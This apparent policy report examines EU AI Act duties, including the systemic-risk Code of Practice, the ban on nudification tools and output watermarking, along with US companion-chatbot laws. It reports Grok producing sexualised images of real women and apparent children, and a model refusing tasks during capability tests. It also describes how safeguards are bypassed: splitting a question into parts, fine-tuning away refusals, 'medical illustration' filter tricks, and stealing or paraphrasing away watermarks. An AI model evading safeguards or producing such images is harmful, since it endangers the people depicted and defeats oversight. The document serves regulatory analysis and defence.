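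The Code is more specific about security than about safety. It lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption, a register of every copy of the model, background checks on staff, and isolated environments for running the model. A signatory that leaves one out must achieve the same objective in another way.

The security commitment ends once the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

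The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. After learning that its model was involved, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must later analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, so an incident can lead to a design change. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but warns that it may not cover future incidents.

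### The Model Report

The company presents its case for release in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report describes the model, its versions and the safeguards on each. It also explains how the company intends the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse requests and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

The central part of the report is a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable. It must cover the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company whose justification depends on nobody getting past its filter must say so. The report must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This lets the AI Office see how much the model's safety depends on the safeguards.

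The company describes every safeguard it uses, how the safeguards meet Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to detect. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

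| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Release of a new model | The AI Office has the report by the time of release |
| Release with a delayed report | An interim report without delay, and the full report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith |
| Deliberate change to a model that requires a new assessment | The company updates the report before the changed version reaches the market |
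| Any confirmed update | The AI Office receives it within five business days |
| No particular event | An update at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed |

The interim report must justify the model's release but need not fully describe the safeguards. The AI Office might therefore not see a full description until three weeks after people start using the model. The Code also does not require the AI Office's approval before release.

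Signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny.

### A model that reaches the biological-risk tier

Suppose a company measures biological risk by giving people with basic laboratory training a set of harmless tasks that stand in for work on a dangerous pathogen. They score 20% using only the internet. The company's Framework defines a tier that starts when people using the model score 50%. At that tier, the company will release the model only if safeguards keep the score below 30%, even when participants use the best attacks its testers can find.

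As safety margins, the company lowers the threshold for the tier by ten percentage points and the limit by five. It therefore treats a score of 40% as reaching the tier, and will release the model only if the score with safeguards is below 25%.

In the first test of a new model, participants score 36%. The model refused several tasks, so the testers repeat the test on a version without refusals and give it better tools. The score rises to 44%. This is below 50%, but the margin puts the model in the tier, so the company needs that tier's safeguards.

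The company plans a hosted release first, keeping the model on its own servers and letting customers use it over the internet. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and filters all traffic, including that of business customers. With the best jailbreaks, participants still score 27%, mostly by splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. The company changes the filter to check whole conversations instead of single messages and runs the assessment again. The score falls to 22%, and it releases the model. If someone later publishes a jailbreak that works, the company can update the filter or switch the model off.

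The stricter filter also blocks some legitimate biologists, so the company offers approved laboratories a version with fewer restrictions. It must assess that version too, because the Code counts versions with limited safeguards as part of the model. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations have largely focused on ordinary public release and have addressed trusted access of this kind less consistently.

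Now suppose the company wants to publish the same model for download, with the same refusal training and a copy of the filter. Anyone who downloads it can leave the filter off and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The testers have to match what likely attackers can do, so they do both. The score is 43%, almost as high as with no safeguards, and the release fails.

| Test | Score | Below 25%? |
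|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | Yes |
| Model without safeguards | 44% | No |
| Hosted model, first filter, jailbreaks | 27% | No |
| Hosted model, improved filter, jailbreaks | 22% | Yes |
| Downloaded model, no filter, refusals removed by fine-tuning | 43% | No |
| Downloaded model trained without the dangerous material, then fine-tuned | 23% | Yes |

Both releases have the same safeguards, but an attacker can only send messages to the hosted model, whereas they control the open-weight one. Measure 5.1 therefore makes the required robustness depend on how the model is released.

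The company can keep the model hosted for now or train a new version without the dangerous material. Suppose it retrains. Its testers try to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the new version on published papers, and participants score 23%. That is under the limit, but the company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and attackers may find better ways to fine-tune it. A five-point margin that was enough for the hosted model may be too small for one that people can download, and the Model Report would have to explain why the margin is sufficient.

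The company might also argue that its release adds little risk because a rival has already published an equally capable model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that measuring risk against a moving baseline can create a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anyone detecting it. The Code limits this argument by requiring the company to justify why the risk from its own model is acceptable. However, the Code does exempt companies from its security commitment for models less capable than one that has already been published.

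### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In the example, the company chose the tasks, the tier, the limit and the margins. If it had set the limit at 50% instead of 30%, the downloaded model would have passed even with its filter and refusals gone. The main objection to the Code's approach is that it gives companies this much discretion. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act leaves the companies that create systemic risk to mitigate it. Carey accepts that they have the expertise but expects them to concentrate on risks they can quantify by technical means. CSET adds that commercial interests could easily make them less cautious.

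CSET also sees an advantage in making companies set their tiers in advance, because they then cannot relax their standards just before a release. This is a little too optimistic, because Signatories can update their Frameworks. An update must keep the Framework at the state of the art, but no rule expressly forbids raising a limit. Still, the company must record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so it would be hard to relax a limit unnoticed.

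The Code is also meant to separate the people who monitor risk from those who gain from a release. One way to comply is to assign the monitoring to a senior executive who does not run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this arrangement in detail.

The main reply to the objection is that companies must justify their choices to the AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is also paying for its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced that the office had chosen it, as part of a consortium that includes GovAI, to develop evaluations of biological threats.

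Independent tests help most when the dispute is about facts. If the company reports a score of 22% and the AI Office's evaluators get 40%, the AI Office has a good reason to reject the report. But if both get 22% and the AI Office considers that too dangerous, the Code has no figure that settles the matter. The AI Office would have to argue that the company's justification is inadequate, and Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code leaves room for discretion over what counts as adequate.

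Even the measurements involve judgement. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused tasks during capability tests. OpenAI cautiously counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. A company that counted refusals as failures would report lower capability, and might keep the same model below a tier. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make such choices and require them to explain each choice.

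GovAI wants companies to report biological risk in a standard format and to name the response that each capability threshold triggers. This would also let the AI Office compare companies' thresholds. If most companies set their limit near 30% on similar tests and one chose 50%, that company would need to explain the difference. For now, GovAI finds such comparisons difficult because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

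## Which safeguards must generative systems carry in the EU?

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves providers to choose their safeguards and argue that they are adequate, but the Act is more specific about what generative systems produce. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards against doing so. Article 50 also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and to mark AI-generated output so that software can recognise it. These rules apply to a small company's image editor as well as to a chatbot built on one of the most capable models.

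### What led to the ban

The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not contain the ban. About a month later, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

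Grok's developer, xAI, first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make images but did not restrict what Grok would make. In mid-January 2026, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act later that month.

Most existing law applied only after someone had made an image. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, points out that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such content spreads on platforms, and that national laws on it vary widely. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both proposed to act earlier, against the tools. Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026.

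### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Recital 11 includes wholly synthetic material in that category, so the material need not depict a real child. The ban does not cover nude pictures of invented adults.

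Under Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, "realistic" refers to the person and not the scene. A believable nude of a real politician on the moon therefore counts as realistic, but a cartoon does not. A tool may brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, but it may not expose more of the body.

The ban also does not cover partial nudity that shows no intimate parts. It would therefore have missed some of the Grok images, many of which put women in bikinis, even though the episode came just before legislators wrote the ban. Some swimwear edits would be borderline because exposed buttocks count as intimate parts.

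The ban on using such systems is narrower than the ban on selling them. It applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Someone who gets such an image by accident does not break the rule, and a private person is not a deployer. If a teenager at home makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, any penalty has to come from other law, such as criminal law. Private people commit much of this abuse, so the AI Act's protection against it depends mostly on what providers build.

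### The test for safeguards

A provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. This rule alone covers an app that its provider advertises for digitally undressing strangers.

A general image generator has many other purposes, so Article 5(1a)(a)(ii) sets a different test for it. The provider may not market the system if all of the following are true:

- its design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
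- people can get that outcome without significant technical modification;
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate" technical measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

Foreseeability is easy to show because, after Grok, no provider of a realistic photo editor can claim surprise that people will try to use it to undress others in images. The word "reproducible" is more useful to providers, since it suggests that one such image in millions is not enough. An authority should probably judge both foreseeability and reproducibility without considering safeguards, because counting filters at this stage would make the separate question about safeguards largely redundant.

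Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards:

- data cleaning;
- refusal training;
- safe prompt design and output controls;
- guardrails that check prompts while the system is running;
- tools that classify and filter content;
- usage restrictions;
- abuse detection;
- notice and action, meaning a way for people to report material and have the provider deal with it.

The list resembles the one in the Code of Practice, and its items are likewise optional. But the recital also defines adequate measures, which the Code does not. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. Installing the same filter as everyone else is therefore not enough, because the provider also needs test results showing that the filter works on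 its own product.

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction. Recitals are not binding, so a strict authority could rely on the article's wording. But it would have to explain how any capable image generator could be lawful, since no known filter stops everything. Under the recital, the ban should also not prevent providers from developing the ability to generate images in general. The more lenient reading is probably right, but neither text specifies how low the failure rate must be.

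Consent is a further difficulty because a filter cannot tell from a photograph whether the person shown agreed to a nude edit. Under Recital 12, a system meant for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent. For an ordinary photo editor, blocking all nudity in edits of real people is simpler, and many providers will probably do this, although it also blocks some lawful uses.

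Testing whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material carries a legal risk because the tester may end up producing it. Recital 13 mentions red-teaming (testing by attack) and evaluation as legitimate activities, but the exception depends on a defence under national law. A provider in a country without a clear defence could use indirect tests, such as checking separately whether the model can draw nudity and whether it can draw children. These tests are safer for the testers but reveal less about how the model would respond to a direct request.

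### The test applied to three products

Suppose a company trains an image model and sells a hosted photo editor that changes users' pictures as they describe. The company tries 2,000 times to make the editor undress adult volunteers in photographs, with their permission. It succeeds 1,500 times with every safeguard switched off and four times with filters on the requests and the finished images.

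The material is foreseeable and reproducible, so the editor's legality depends on its safeguards. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the editor will produce about 100 prohibited images a month if users make 50,000 such attempts. The company's case would be good if comparable editors had a similar failure rate, and weak if their rate were a tenth of that, because its filters would then be behind the state of the art. If all four successes came from one trick that works almost every time, the 0.2% average would also understate the risk, because the failure rate will rise as people share the trick.

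The company must also act when users find a way past its filter, such as asking for a "medical illustration". It has a good defence if it blocks the trick within days and repeats its tests. If it leaves the gap open for months, it may breach the ban even if the filter was adequate at launch.

Suppose the company opens a second website for professional artists, with the same model and no filters. Its terms of use forbid nude images of real people, but three-quarters of attempts to make them succeed without users modifying anything. The ban almost certainly covers this website. Although recital 12's list includes usage restrictions, these terms alone prevent almost nothing.

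The result would be less certain if the company had trained the model itself to refuse, because the test does not specifically require a filter. It would also be less certain if the company only sold other businesses access to the model for use in their own products. The ban covers AI systems, so the company could argue that it had sold a model and that each business was responsible for the system it built. If the company also gave customers a web page for trying the model, it would be hard to argue that the page was not a system.

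Finally, suppose the company publishes a version for download, with a small program for running it. The company trained this version without nude images, and none of the 2,000 attempts to get the prohibited material succeeds. Someone would first have to retrain the model on several hundred explicit pictures.

| Product | Foreseeable and reproducible? | Without significant modification? | Adequate safeguards? | Likely result |
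|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted editor with filters | Yes | Yes | Depends on test results and on how quickly the company corrects failures | Probably lawful |
| Same model on a website without filters | Yes | Yes | No | Ban applies |
| Open-weight model that needs retraining | Only after retraining | Probably not | Cleaned training data, but little control after release | Probably lawful, but uncertain |

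The open-weight case depends on what "significant" means, which the Act does not define. If it refers to how much the model changes, retraining is significant because it alters the model's parameters. If it refers to the effort involved, a court might not find retraining significant, since a person with a gaming computer and an online guide can sometimes retrain an image model slightly in an evening. If someone then publishes the result as an add-on file, everyone else only has to download it. The company could fairly reply that the add-on's publisher made the dangerous change. But if the model could already draw nudes and the only obstacle was a filter that users could delete from the program, the company would struggle to call the deletion a significant modification.

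Publishing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems excludes those covered by Articles 5 and 50. But under recital 12, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and open-source release is listed as an example. The provider could, for instance, publish a safer version and warn the sites that host the old one.

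### The concerns of open-source developers

AlgorithmWatch supported the ban while it was still under negotiation, but feared that careless wording would punish the wrong people. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard, so a provider should not be liable for every conceivable use of its product. They wanted only providers and deployers without adequate safeguards to be liable. If a third party built an application on a model and removed the protections, they wanted the third party to be liable, not the model's provider. They also asked legislators to consider extra protection for open-source developers who take reasonable precautions.

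The final text largely addresses these concerns. A provider with adequate safeguards does not breach the ban just because someone defeats them, and the reference to significant modification should protect many developers whose models other people retrain. But the new paragraphs of Article 5 contain no express rule that moves liability to whoever removed the safeguards, and no safe harbour for small open-source projects. A volunteer who publishes an image generator must judge what is "reasonable and adequate" without a compliance department, and risks a fine of up to €35 million if that judgement is wrong. Some volunteers may stop publishing, while others may clean their training data more carefully, which is the kind of safeguard that holds up best once a model is published.

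Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch wanted apps that edit pictures of real people to generally require those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire. Legislators adopted a narrower ban that covers only intimate and sexually explicit material, so Article 5 does not require consent for harmless edits to a friend's photo.

### The first days of the ban

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before they know the Commission's final view. The final guidelines will supplement the Commission's existing ones on prohibited practices and, like them, will not be binding.

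National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Under recital 31, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release, adds that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. It also announces that the Commission has sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

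App stores are a sensible target because the makers of these apps may be hard to find. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the law, but better guidance will not remove sites built for nudification, because they fail the safeguard test whatever safeguards they add. The test is more likely to change the behaviour of companies with well-known products and a European business to lose.

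### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 is mainly concerned with deception. A label saying "made with AI" is more useful against that than against other harms, and it does little for someone whose fake nude is circulating at school. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes duties for providers and one for deployers, who must tell people when they encounter deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

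Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure those people are told they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest. A telephone agent can say so in its opening sentence, and a chat window can display a permanent notice. Providers don't have to give this information where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. It is presumably obvious to someone who opens a well-known chatbot's app, but it may not be to someone who rings a dentist and hears a natural voice offering appointments.

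This rule is harder to apply to AI agents that contact strangers. Suppose a user tells an agent to email ten landlords about a flat. The landlords never chose to talk to an AI, and the emails arrive under the user's name. The better view is that an agent with an email tool interacts directly with whoever receives its messages, at least when it writes and answers them without the user's review. The provider could argue instead that it designed the agent to interact with its user, and that the emails are the user's own. A line disclosing the AI at the end of each email would be an easy way to satisfy the duty, although a user who controls the account might be able to remove it.

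### Marking the output

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated, but people need not be able to see the mark. The method a provider uses must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable, but only to the extent that is "technically feasible", with allowance for cost, the type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The Act does not define "effective", "interoperable", "robust" or "reliable". In their usual technical sense, an effective mark is one that a detector finds, and an interoperable mark is one that other companies' software can also read. A robust mark survives ordinary changes such as cropping or compression. A reliable detector rarely mistakes human work for AI output. These aims can conflict, because if a company publishes everything needed to read its mark, other companies can detect it, but an attacker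 can also keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark.

Unlike Article 9(5), Article 50(2) expressly mentions cost, so a provider can refuse a method that is feasible but very expensive. Article 50(2) also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. This exemption clearly covers correcting the spelling in an email, but not writing the email from a one-line instruction. Rewriting a rude email as a polite one is a less clear case, because the email's request stays the same but nearly every sentence changes.

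The European Commission published its guidelines on Article 50's transparency duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), less than two weeks before the duties began to apply. The extra time for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, the same day the nudification ban began. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7%.

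### The code of practice on marking

A separate voluntary code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. The second draft, from March 2026, based marking on two layers, secured metadata and a watermark. The metadata is a digitally signed record attached to the file that can show which tool made the file and when. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. The draft made fingerprinting and logging optional. Fingerprinting computes a short code from each output so that the provider can recognise it later, and logging keeps a record of the output.

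Using both layers helps because they fail in different ways. Signed metadata can carry detailed information and is hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and some websites delete it when a user uploads a picture. An image watermark can survive a screenshot but usually carries much less information. If both are present, a journalist can read the full history of an untouched file and still learn something from a copy. The protection is weakest for plain text, because copying a paragraph from a chatbot doesn't copy the metadata, which leaves only the watermark.

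The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026, *Η Κομισιόν προωθεί τη διαφάνεια σε περιεχόμενο της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*). Recital 41 of the amending regulation states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, so an authority can still find a signatory's marks inadequate. Even so, following the code saves a company from having to produce its own explanation of its methods.

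Companies other than AI developers can also sign the code. Dentsu announced in August 2026 that it had become the first global marketing and advertising holding company to do so. An advertising group mostly publishes content made with AI tools and probably trains few large models, so its signature may matter more for the labels on advertisements than for watermarks.

### How a text watermark works

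A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), proposed hiding a pattern in these choices. For each new word:

1. the software combines a secret key with the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, "marked" and "unmarked";
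2. it slightly raises the probability of every marked word;
3. it picks the next word as usual.

If "lovely" is marked and "pleasant" is not, the model is slightly more likely to describe the weather as lovely. Readers don't notice, because the marked half of the vocabulary changes with every word. Someone with the key can work out which words were marked at each point and count how many appear in the text, without needing the model.

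A person who knows nothing of the key will use marked words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, that is 100 on average. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. Suppose the detector finds 130 marked words. The z-score measures how many standard deviations that is above the average:

*z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2*

Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts would score this high, so the text almost certainly carries the watermark. But if universities treated any score above 4 as proof of AI use, even that strict threshold would produce about 30 false accusations in a million essays that students had written themselves.

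### Short and paraphrased texts

The same watermark is much harder to detect in a short text. If 65% of the words in a 40-word product review are marked, the same share as before, that is 26 marked words instead of the expected 20, and z is only 1.9. About one in 25 human texts of that length would score at least as high by chance. With 65% of its words marked, a text needs nearly 180 words to reach a z of 4.

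Paraphrasing weakens the pattern. Replacing one word can change whether both it and the next word count as marked, because each word determines how the software splits the vocabulary for the next. If a paraphrasing tool removes half of the surplus, so that 115 words in 200 are marked instead of 130, the score falls to 2.1. The detector then needs four times as many words to reach the original score.

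| Text | Marked words | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unchanged | 130 | 4.2 |
| 40 words, unchanged | 26 | 1.9 |
| 200 words, paraphrased | 115 | 2.1 |
| 800 words, paraphrased | 460 | 4.2 |

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed 800 tokens on average, roughly 600 words, to recognise the watermark at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, which is short enough for checking a long essay but too long for a social media post.

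Google has used a different text watermark, SynthID, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared nearly 20 million watermarked and ordinary responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. Marking text is therefore feasible on a large scale, and a big provider would struggle to argue otherwise. However, Google warns in its documentation that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and that the watermark is less effective on factual answers, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

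Watermarks can also be forged. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), sent many queries to watermarked models and worked out enough of the hidden rules to imitate them. For less than $50, they could remove watermarks or add them to other text, with an average success rate above 80%. An attacker could use this to make a person's genuine statement look AI-generated. A detected watermark is therefore weaker evidence that text is AI-generated when somebody has a motive to fake it.

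Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible, so a provider does not breach it merely because a paraphrasing tool defeats its watermark. The provider may still have to consider other methods. Krishna and colleagues stored a model's past outputs and searched them for passages with a similar meaning (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). This method detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. However, it raises privacy problems because the provider must keep what its users generate, and it cannot work for an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer.

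## What design features do other countries require?

Article 50 of the AI Act requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI by the first interaction but does not require a reminder later. New York requires a notice at the start and another every three hours. Besides requiring specific features like these, lawmakers can make a company publish and follow a safety plan, as California does for the most powerful models, or set scores that a service should reach in a test, as China does.

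### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Both states regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. The duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to users, even if another company supplies the model. The two states define a companion differently, which matters most for general-purpose products.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, covers a system that gives humanlike responses if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces, covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.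 It exempts systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

A general chatbot probably counts as a companion in California, but probably not in New York, if it remembers last week's conversation and will discuss a break-up but never asks about the user's feelings unprompted. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, also expect California's definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but that exemption is little help to a product with many other uses.

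SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties have separate triggers:

- If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not.
- If any user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The referral is part of a wider protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and an operator without a protocol may not run the chatbot at all.
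- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI in every case. At least every three hours of continuing use, it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

New York's law has applied since November 2025 and has no special rules for minors. Companion operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (though once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. In California, an injured user can sue for actual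 damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An inspector can check most of this in an afternoon by typing a sentence about suicide and seeing whether a hotline number appears, but this test doesn't show whether the number helps. A chatbot could display the number and then continue discussing methods of suicide. That would be hard to defend in California, which requires a protocol for preventing such content. New York's wording is looser, because the only response to a suicidal user it specifies is the referral.

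The three-hour reminder is even easier to satisfy without reducing harm. A conversation of two hours and fifty minutes never triggers it, and neither state defines when a conversation stops "continuing", so a ten-minute break may restart the three-hour count. The reminder also doesn't help a user who already knows the chatbot is software but depends on it anyway.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods". The law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filters will not be enough. The referral count will be difficult to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that detection has become more sensitive.

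### The newer laws for minors

California has already strengthened its rules for minors. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

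The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they admit children, they must by default turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit each child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Few companies will want to impose the same limits on adults, as they must if they don't check ages.

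The law also lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that the operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent in conversations with children. They include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, and flattery out of proportion to the context. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The text lets the operator choose between these, although Lecher describes notifying parents as a requirement. The operator has this choice at least until it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

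Besides requiring named features, Adam's Law requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take measures that reasonably mitigate those risks. A company that includes every listed feature can still breach the law if it fails to address a danger found in its own assessment. Independent auditors will check compliance, with the first audits of existing chatbots due by 1 January 2029, although operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion bill sets up a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bill because it would give California its own auditing regime before national and international AI standards are settled.

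The law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. For those six months, California will not require the three-hour reminder for children, and this statute will have no specific rule against sexual images. The requirements for a crisis protocol and for a notice on chatbots that could pass as human will still apply.

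New York passed a stricter law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) goes beyond the narrow definition of a companion to cover any generative system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes practically every general-purpose chatbot. An assistant for research or technical help is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

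The law bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors. Some cover plainly dangerous content, such as content that promotes suicide or eating disorders. Others cover ordinary chatbot behavior, including flattery, outputs framed as personal opinions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user. One category allows the attorney general to add features by regulation. An operator may offer these features only to users it has established are not minors, and each violation can cost up to $25,000.

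California requires reasonable measures, but New York bans features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction. If a student asks a chatbot to choose between two essay openings and it picks one, a strict reader could call that a personal opinion. The operator would answer that a design feature is a settled tendency of the product, not a single sentence. This reading is more workable, but the phrase "at any point" counts against it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, raises the same problem in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, asking where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

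New York's rule on chatbot memory shows how regulating a specific feature can backfire. A chatbot may not use health information that a minor disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Suppose a girl describes her eating disorder on Monday and asks for a 600-calorie diet on Wednesday. Her disclosure would be a good reason to refuse, but the law appears to forbid the chatbot from using it. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

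| Law | Chatbots covered | Reminder that it is an AI | Other limits for minors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | If it could pass as human; for known minors always, then every three hours | Measures against sexual content | In force; rules for minors end on 1 January 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Same | For children, repeated "periodically" | One hour a session, two hours a day; fourteen behaviours to prevent | Signed; main duties from 1 July 2027 |
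| New York, 2025 law | Designed to simulate a relationship | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | None | In force |
| New York, 2026 law | Nearly all conversational AI | No set interval | Twelve banned categories of features | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 |

The time limits in Adam's Law address the harm more directly than a reminder does, because they end the session without relying on the child to act. But they apply only to chatbots controlled by the same operator, so a child who reaches the limit on one can switch to another company's.

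### Published safety plans

By contrast, California and New York laws specify almost no design features for the most powerful models and leave each developer to write its own plan.

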